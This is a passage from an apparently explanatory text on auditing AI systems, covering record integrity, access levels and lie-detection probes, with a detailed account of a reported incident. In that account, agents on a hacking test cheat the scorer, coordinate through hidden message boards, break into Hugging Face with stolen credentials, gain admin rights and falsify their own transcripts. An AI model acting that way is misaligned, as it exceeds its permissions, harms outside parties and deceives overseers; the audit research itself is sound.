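A customer who asks about a parcel has not agreed to let an auditor read the conversation. For its main results, OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and traffic from its coding tool and its API, the interface through which other companies use its models. Software removed identifying details before the analysis, and OpenAI published only aggregate rates. These protections are sensible, but the rates therefore cover only part of how people use OpenAI's models. If the shop's builder rents its model through OpenAI's API, the rates include none of the shop's conversations with customers.

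Outside evaluators generally cannot see production conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and test a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Replaying about 100,000 of these with newer OpenAI models predicted the rates of misbehaviour in production to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the others. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so an outsider could not learn much from it about an assistant that looks up orders.

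Redaction can destroy evidence an auditor needs. If the builder replaces every email address with "[email]", the auditor can no longer tell whether the address the customer gave matched the one on the order. The builder could instead replace each address with its own code throughout the trace, so that the auditor can compare two addresses without learning either.

Deletion is a harder limit on what an auditor can check. Suppose the shop deletes its traces after 30 days to protect customers. An auditor who arrives in January cannot sample traces from November, and if she discovers that the grader overlooked partial addresses, she can regrade only the traces that remain. The shop could let her draw a small random sample every week, then redact the sample and keep it for longer. It would then hold a few thousand old conversations instead of millions.

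### When a result lapses

An audit result can go out of date even if the builder never changes the model. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour over time and found that they often varied more within a release than between consecutive releases. OpenAI was also updating system prompts and other settings during these periods, so the figures do not show how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in the first month may no longer be accurate later in the same release.

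Old results can still be informative. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted rates of misbehaviour no better overall than the simplest forecast, which was that each kind would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays did better mainly where rates changed a lot, and a builder cannot know beforehand which rates those will be.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state, with every conclusion, the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and which changes would require a new review. Auditors would check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Governance, safety culture and security arrangements change slowly and would get a thorough review once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously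 monitor whatever changes fastest, including the live service's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it.

If a condition stops holding, the certificate would automatically drop to a lower status until someone reviews the change. A simpler version gives each certificate an expiry date. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones. Brundage and colleagues point to precedents in information security, where certified organisations must maintain their controls continuously, and in aviation, where a company must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

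The shop's certificate could specify manifest-0057. A program would compare that identifier with the one in each new trace and suspend the certificate at the first mismatch. This would detect a new prompt or a disabled filter within minutes, but it would not detect that thieves had started to use the chat.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a way to keep the whole argument for a system's safety up to date automatically. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the context and the evidence itself. The evidence field holds a hash of the exact file tested and a link to the test log. Rules then combine claims about the system's parts into claims about the system. In one example, a system that answers questions from documents counts as "truthful" only if its data has passed an accuracy check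 and its search step scores above 0.90 on a standard measure. Before each release, software checks the records against a safety policy and blocks any release that does not comply. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype.

The design should make it hard to release a new component using an old component's test, because the hashes would not match. But the design depends on the combining rules being right, and some of them are guesses. Zhao suggests using the lower score as a conservative estimate for a pair of models that vote together, such as two with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If the pair gives an answer only when both models agree, however, it could be right on as few as 40% of inputs.

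The main objection to all these schemes is that nobody has agreed how large a change must be before it matters. Brundage and colleagues concede this and contrast it with financial auditing, which has thresholds for what counts as material. If any new hash voids the certificate, correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would void it, and the shop would soon stop taking suspensions seriously. If only a new model voids it, the builder could give order_lookup much wider permissions and keep the certificate. The builder and auditor could agree in advance that changes to the model, the tools' permissions or the filter suspend the certificate at once, while a new prompt only requires another run of the leak test. That would work for one shop, but other auditors might choose different rules, and customers could not easily compare their certificates.

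A threshold based on the leak rate itself would be fairer, but small changes in rare failures are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 47,000 graded conversations from before the change and 47,000 from after it. A shop with a million conversations a month collects 47,000 in a day and a half, and a program could grade most of them, but a shop with 1,000 a month would need almost four years to collect them.

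## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

The builder wrote the traces, grades and run logs that all these calculations use, and it wants the auditor to reach a favourable conclusion. Before she relies on them, she needs to know whether anyone has changed them, left something out or made something up. The record of the shop's leak test could fail her in four ways:

| Property | Meaning | How the leak-test record could lack it |
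|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since its source wrote it | An engineer changes "6 leaks" to "2 leaks" a week later |
| Completeness | Nothing relevant is missing | The company ran the test twice and kept only the better run |
| Authenticity | The stated source wrote it | An engineer typed an entry and put the harness's name on it |
| Accuracy | It was true when the source wrote it | The harness recorded "filter on" after the filter had crashed |

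A record can have three of these properties without the fourth. In the last example, the harness wrote the entry, nobody has altered it since, and nothing is missing from the log, but the entry is inaccurate because the filter was off. Cryptography can protect integrity and authenticity. The auditor needs a second source of information about the same events to check completeness and accuracy.

### Making changes visible

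In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's code from the entry's text together with the code of the entry before it. Three entries from the day of the leak test could look like this, with invented codes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous code | This entry's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10, leak test starts | none | a41c |
| 2 | 11:45, leak test ends: 6 leaks in 2,000 conversations | a41c | 7be2 |
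| 3 | 13:20, product test starts | 7be2 | d905 |

Suppose an engineer later changes the six leaks to two. The code of entry 2 becomes, say, 13f8, but entry 3 still contains the old code, 7be2, so anyone who recomputes the codes will find the mismatch. The engineer could hide it by recomputing entry 3, which takes a fraction of a second, but then the last code would no longer be d905. The chain is useful only if somebody outside the company already has d905. That one code is enough to check every entry before it, so the builder could email the latest code to the auditor each evening. The builder could still rewrite the current day's entries before sending the email.

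A digital signature shows which source an entry came from. The harness uses a private key to compute a signature from the entry's text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly that text. If the engineers can use the key too, the auditor cannot tell their entries from the harness's.

The times in the table come from the builder's own clock, which the builder can set to any time. An outside timestamping service receives a file's hash, adds the time and signs the two together, without seeing the file. This proves that the file existed by then, though it may be much older. To show that a file is not older than a certain day, the builder can include in it something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices.

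An append-only log lets an operator add new entries but not change or delete old ones. Organisations that issue website security certificates already use public logs of this kind, so that a site's owner can spot a certificate she never asked for. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code, the root, remains. To prove that a trace is in a log of a million, the operator supplies about 20 codes, one for each round of pairing. The auditor recomputes the root from the trace and these codes, without needing to see any other customer's trace. A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator, so people who rely on a log should compare the roots they receive.

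None of these methods forces anyone to write an entry. If an engineer runs the leak test on a laptop that isn't connected to the log, finds 14 leaks and tells nobody, the chain will still be intact. The chain also protects a false entry from alteration just as well as it protects a true one.

### Finding runs that nobody logged

Preregistration makes omissions visible if an outsider holds the plan. Before each test, the builder sends the auditor a plan containing the system's manifest, the number of conversations, the definition of a leak and the number of runs. Each planned run gets its own number, and the record must later include a result for that run or a reason why there isn't one.

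If a plan must stay secret until the test, for instance so that engineers can't tune the assistant to pass it, the testers can register only the plan's hash and reveal the plan afterwards. They should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise an engineer could hash a few thousand likely plans and see which one matches. The auditor should also insist on seeing every registered plan, because a company could register 20 plans with different definitions of a leak, run the test once and reveal only the plan that gives the best score.

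Registration does not stop a company from running the test in secret, fixing what went wrong and then registering a later run as its first. But the secret run uses computing power, which somebody usually records for billing.

An auditor can reconcile two records by comparing what each shows about the same activity. The shop assistant's builder rents its model from a provider that counts tokens for billing. Suppose the 2,000 conversations in the leak test used 6,000 tokens each, or 12 million in all, and the other logged tests used 1 million. If the provider billed the testing account for 31 million tokens that week, 18 million are unexplained, enough for another 3,000 conversations. An engineer may simply have used them in two days of debugging the harness. The auditor can ask what they were used for and check the answer against the provider's request timestamps. She should also check that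 the provider billed for every run in the log, since somebody may have invented a run that was not billed.

This method easily misses small runs. At the same rate, the 300 attack conversations would use 1.8 million tokens, less than 6% of that week's bill. The method also misses anything an engineer does through a private account. A developer that runs models on its own servers receives no bill from a provider, so the auditor has to use the developer's internal records of processor time. A whole evaluation may be too small to notice in those records.

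Outsiders sometimes find activity that a builder has left out of its public account. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. According to The Next Web, they found that OpenAI agents had made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming site, and had been using it to share ways of cheating on tasks. The incident dated from May, and OpenAI had known about it for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Fortune (2026) describes similar finds elsewhere, including a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University where agents had left one user's access key and their own queries about FBI crime data. The people who found these traces were not auditing OpenAI and could not tell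 how much else was missing, but they showed that its public account was incomplete.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators who can see a developer's own files can check much more directly whether those files are complete. The most detailed public example concerns OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, and many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 discovered they could leave one another messages in a software store that OpenAI ran for its agents, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn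 how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI was storing transcripts of the agents' work, but for about a week it did not know what they had done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out how the break-in affected its data, and on July 20 found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic then reviewed stored transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it found in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

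*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation that OpenAI agreed to on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

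The agreement limited them to seven questions. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. It covered June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

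The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other non-public information from the published report. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and said its own researchers could not use either.

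### Which transcripts the investigators saw

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses, the flaws the agents had exploited or the location of the main message board. After the first visit, the investigators still had substantial doubts about how OpenAI had assembled the set and how complete it was.

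OpenAI had also given the investigators a copy of the main message board, which they could compare with the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. That sample was too small for a good estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

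The investigators had already asked for broader data after the first visit. OpenAI chose to use the existing set and let them describe its gaps, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. After the 30% result, OpenAI invited them back and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from the two models involved, dated July 7 to 13, that contained the name of the message board's location. OpenAI had listed the same location among its first search terms, so the list does not explain why the first set was so much smaller. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

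The new selection rule was better partly because it was simple enough for an outsider to work out what it would miss, mainly agents that took part in the attack without ever using the main board. The investigators could also match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. After the second visit they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, but with the larger set they could reconstruct whole projects, in which some agents gave up the chance to pass their own task so they could gather information for the others.

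They repeated the completeness test with 100 random messages on any subject. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote the message and six to an agent but not a specific action, and they could not trace one. (Their breakdown of the six lists seven, so the table adds up to 101.) They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is 4.7%, so the sample barely supports "over 95%".

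Because the investigators sampled messages rather than agents, an agent that wrote a thousand messages had a thousand times the weight of an agent that wrote one. Agents that only read the board could not appear in the sample. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, including on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through its software store, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully. Their copy of the board contained only the 1.2 million entries that began with the agents' usual prefix. With an OpenAI researcher's help, they confirmed that the other 18.8 million entries did not look like deliberate messages.

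Most of the transcripts the investigators did have were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's machine had reset and lost its recent records, and some seemed to stop early. The investigators therefore estimated that they had covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board. The 93 exact matches in a sample of 100 are consistent with this estimate, though a sample of that size leaves a range of 86% to 97%.

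The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times and no times for individual actions, so nobody could tell which agent had done something first. OpenAI said it was not feasible to reconstruct these times in the time available. The investigators instead found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test made the method look more accurate than it was, because known times tended to be close together. As a further check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

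### Entries that the agents falsified

On the third visit, the investigators found that agents had put false information into their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, just over 7%, had entries that did not match what the agent had done. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the automated scorer, not human readers.

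All the false entries found were small experiments that a reader could easily recognise. None showed an agent using the method on a large scale to hide something important, but a more skilful falsification would also have been harder to find. The true share is probably above 7%, because the automated search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

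A hash chain would not have exposed any of these entries, because OpenAI's software recorded them at the time and nobody needed to alter them later, so the hashes would all have matched. The remedy is a second record on a machine that the agent cannot reach. Hugging Face had one, since the agents' actions passed through its servers. It says it cut off their access on July 13, which agrees with the transcripts.

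Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries in their transcripts, but the investigators found no case in which they had succeeded by July 13. The investigators were less sure about the message board. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers it ran on, so they could probably have changed old messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that mattered, but they cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had been sending an outsider a hash of the board's contents each evening, the investigators could have checked OpenAI's copy against the last hash from before agents gained those rights.

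### Using AI to read the traces

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read one of two million tokens, and the investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts. They gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model searched every transcript 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Other agents then studied the top-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports.

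Wijk and colleagues report several errors in their AI-assisted analysis. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. An earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified entries. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but their AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, so they often had to accept the conclusions.

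The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the summary, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. If an auditor uses one model to check another, both may have the same bias, especially if they come from the same developer.

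GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they doubt they would have noticed. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes. But they also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

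An auditor in their position could test the AI analysts as she would a grader, by planting known examples of misconduct to see how many they find, then reading a random selection of transcripts in which the analysts found nothing. She could also repeat the most important searches with another developer's model. She would learn little from the planted examples about an AI analyst that recognised them as a test.

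### Whether the access was good enough

The investigators thanked OpenAI for its openness and called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice, each time in response to weaknesses they had described in a draft.

By METR's own standard, however, the access was limited. The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what outsiders would need for a thorough investigation of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list.

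| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |
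| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report did this, and it established what the agents did between July 7 and 13 far better than OpenAI's word alone could have. It provides no assurance about the months before or the days after. Nine days after it came out, Reuters published the DseWiki story, which bore directly on whether there was a wider pattern, a question the report had excluded.

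The investigators also did not vouch for the company's own account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security firm CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings, and states that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and the agreement did not let them check its claims. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents and contains no code or actual messages between them, whereas Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its own systems.

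The harder objection concerns independence. OpenAI chose the dates, could redact the findings and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. This puts pressure on the investigators even though they took no payment, and they acknowledge part of it. They write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

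OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting the quotations and withholding some facts about how it had trained and used the main model. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, thinks AI companies could give inspectors access despite this concern. She points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

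A company's right to redact does less damage if readers can find out when the company has used it. According to a statement at the top of the August report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except in the places marked. METR later reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which also had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

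## How much access an auditor needs, and how secrets are protected

The outside investigators at OpenAI could learn from transcripts what the agents had done, but could not run the main model to test whether it would do so again. An auditor should therefore decide which claim she is checking before negotiating access.

### Kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to a system and sees its outputs, as a customer does. With grey-box access, she also sees part of what happens in between, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token. With white-box access, she sees all of the model's weights and all of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. She can also change the model, for example by training it further to find out whether a dangerous skill is missing or only suppressed. Sources classify token probabilities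 differently. Brundage and colleagues include them at their lowest level of audit, while *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats them as the first step beyond black-box access.

To check claims that are more about the company than the model, an auditor needs training details, logs, decision records or conversations with staff. The table shows how each kind of access applies to the shop assistant.

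| Access | A claim it can settle | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | "The assistant cannot leak an order": one leak disproves it | "No secret phrase makes the assistant skip the email check" |
| Grey-box | "Asked for this address by a stranger, the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of starting its reply with it" | "The model refuses to protect the customer, not because it suspects a test" |
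| White-box | "These weights produced this logged reply": she runs the same input herself | "The company has no other, less careful version" |
| Training details | "The test questions do not appear word for word in the training data" | "The model will behave as its training intended" |
| Logs | "The filter blocked this draft on 12 November" | "Nobody tested the assistant on a private laptop" |
| Staff | "The engineers on this team know whom to tell about a leak" | "The engineers always report leaks" |
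| Decision records | "A manager saw the leak results before approving the release" | "The pass mark was strict enough" |

Grey-box access can save a lot of testing when a failure is rare. A model writes one token at a time, so an auditor who can see the token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a particular reply. If a stranger asks where a customer lives, and the model gives the three tokens of "14 Elm Road" probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.9, it will begin its reply with the address about once in 3,700 attempts. An auditor with black-box access would need about 11,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this even once. The calculation covers only one wording of the leak, so "She lives at 14 Elm Road" needs a separate one.

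White-box access is most useful when the builder or the model may be hiding something. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which researchers looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. The game does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which lie detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors without it.

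Even with complete access to one model, an auditor can misjudge the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an abstraction error. For example, the shop assistant's builder might give its own support staff a second version, with refunds switched on and no privacy filter. An audit of the public version could be accurate and still miss the riskier one. A company might also protect its public service well but store its weights on poorly protected machines. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

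### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of leading AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The access in the table is cumulative.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; token probabilities and written reasoning; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; some training data; past incidents; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; any process, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections of buildings at short notice |
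| Methods | The auditor's own tests of dangerous skills; limited red-teaming; interviews about who is responsible for what | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Continuous automated monitoring; research on the models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks, including destroying samples to look for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers |
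| What can go undetected | Skills that only expert elicitation reveals; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or collusion | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
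| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment soon | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment soon |

At each higher level, the auditor relies less on what the company tells her. At AAL-1, she accepts most of it without checking. If the shop assistant's builder said that its test database held 40,000 invented customers, she would probably believe it. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, so she would repeat some of the test conversations and could discover that the database was empty. She would still assume that the company was not trying to deceive her and that the parts she sampled were typical of the rest.

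At AAL-3, the auditor directly verifies everything important. She assumes only that the monitoring works and that at least one of several auditors is honest and competent. At AAL-4, she allows for a well-funded, skilled company that cheats whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control and suggest that governments might need it to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

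A clean result at AAL-1 or AAL-2 is therefore better evidence against mistakes than against fraud. Brundage and colleagues think every leading AI system should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced companies should soon move to AAL-2. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". A small firm that sells an AI shop assistant could hardly afford even the lowest estimate, but its auditor can still mark which of her conclusions depend on claims by the firm that she couldn't verify.

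The date for AAL-2 has passed. *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage), which introduced a think tank for AI auditing, mentioned plans for pilot audits, but no public report of an audit at AAL-2 or above appears to have followed. Companies have meanwhile begun to offer deeper access without using these labels. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that in September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training.

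The assurance these arrangements provide depends on what the evaluators can see. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks embedded evaluators to disclose the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation. With those details, a reader could place an embedded evaluation on the AAL scale even if the company did not.

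### Trading access for data and computing power

Negotiations over audits tend to focus on access to the model, but an auditor also needs data and computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far each can replace the others. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor would see and outputs a verdict. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it had, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained. For every combination, they trained probes 64 times with different random choices and scored them on cases not used in training. If two combinations gave equally good audits, an auditor could swap one for the other.

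In the first task, the probes estimated the "fairness gap" of a classifier, a program that answers yes or no, for example on whether to approve a loan. The gap is the difference between the classifier's average answers for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes and allowed the probes 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, except with the smallest probes. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3.

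This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's answers. An auditor who simply compared 50 answers from each group would estimate the gap with a standard error of at most 10 percentage points, but with two answers from each group the standard error could be as high as 50. Getting more answers would help her far more than knowing how the classifier reached them.

The second task was to catch a company that answers a question about one loan applicant with the model's response for another. The team trained 1,500 more classifiers. For each false answer, they substituted the most similar applicant for whom the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, here the chance that a probe gives a random false answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Probes given only the "yes" or "no" answers scored about 0.50,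 the same as guessing, regardless of their size or number of queries.

The probes improved mainly with greater access to the classifier. Seeing the numerical score behind each answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. A network computes its answer in successive stages, called hidden layers. Access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, perhaps because it preserves details about the applicant that later layers lose. Even with full access, the average reached only about 0.69, so the typical probe was still unreliable. Raising the number of queries above about 100 per classifier or enlarging the probes beyond the smallest sizes helped little.

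The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under an instruction to deceive the user. The probes had to identify the lies without access to that instruction. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model judged the same statement correctly at other times.

Probes with access to one hidden layer detected these lies almost as well as probes with access to more. The layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each earlier layer added 0.01 or less. Much more data could partly replace this access. The probes scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 30 times as many transcripts (3,000) and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. Making a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

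These averages hide large differences between models. Probes that could read only the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, unlike the other three, more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator who tested an access rule only on Gemma might conclude that auditors need only the text, and the rule would then work badly for Mistral.

The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new ones. In one new kind, a model denied knowing something after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under pressure picked a different answer from its usual one, and the probes did no better than guessing on two of the models. Extra data often made performance worse, probably because the probes learned features specific to the lies they were trained on,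 such as traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor who reports a lie detector's score should therefore also state which kinds of lies it was tested on.

If a company refuses to show its model's internals, the auditor can reasonably ask for more queries and computing power instead, as long as these would let her test her claim. They would probably work well for the fairness gap but not at all for the false answers, because the probes got no information from plain "yes" and "no" answers, however many there were.

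Real audits are harder than these simulations. The researchers knew the right answers and used them to train the probes, whereas a real auditor seldom has even 100 replies that she knows are lies. The classifiers had only five inputs each, and the language models' replies came from a benchmark. No simulated company tried to fake its hidden layers, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than faking an answer. The researchers also did not vary access to weights, training data, internal documents or deployment logs, so their results don't show whether an auditor could do without the tool logs that exposed the shop's empty database.

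The scores could be too high or too low. The charts that compare combinations of resources show the best of the 64 runs, picked by its score on the test cases, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are. But a better method might get higher scores from the same resources.

### Why companies withhold material

A rival or a government that stole a leading model's weights could use the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading companies. Privacy law restricts who may see some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some technical details. Companies also worry about auditors who work for several of them. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used it to extract training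 data or to train a competing model on the replies.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" as an addition to internal testing in its report on third-party assessments. The Forum says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and that companies should protect their weights and training data. It also says that assessors should show they can keep secrets before they receive any. This matters most when a company gives them access to a version of its model with fewer safeguards than the public one.

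The Forum wants access to depend on what the assessment is for. Someone who confirms the company's own results may need the model, the methods and the original scores, while someone who tries new methods usually needs more time with the model and less documentation. The Forum warns that exact replication is often difficult because an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full description of the original test, and some test methods reveal company secrets. It still recommends replication for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

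Giving auditors the minimum necessary access is sensible, but someone has to decide what is necessary. The shop assistant's builder might honestly think that an auditor checking the leak rate needs only the conversations and the grades. Without the tool calls, though, she could not discover that most of the tests ran against an empty database. The Forum also concedes that documents describe how a company intended its safeguards to work and may not show how they work in practice, so an auditor who receives only documents could miss similar problems. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

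Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals, according to two people familiar with the talks. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source said the details a company most wants to protect can be the same ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method might be both a company's main advantage and the reason its model misbehaves.

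### Methods of protecting secrets

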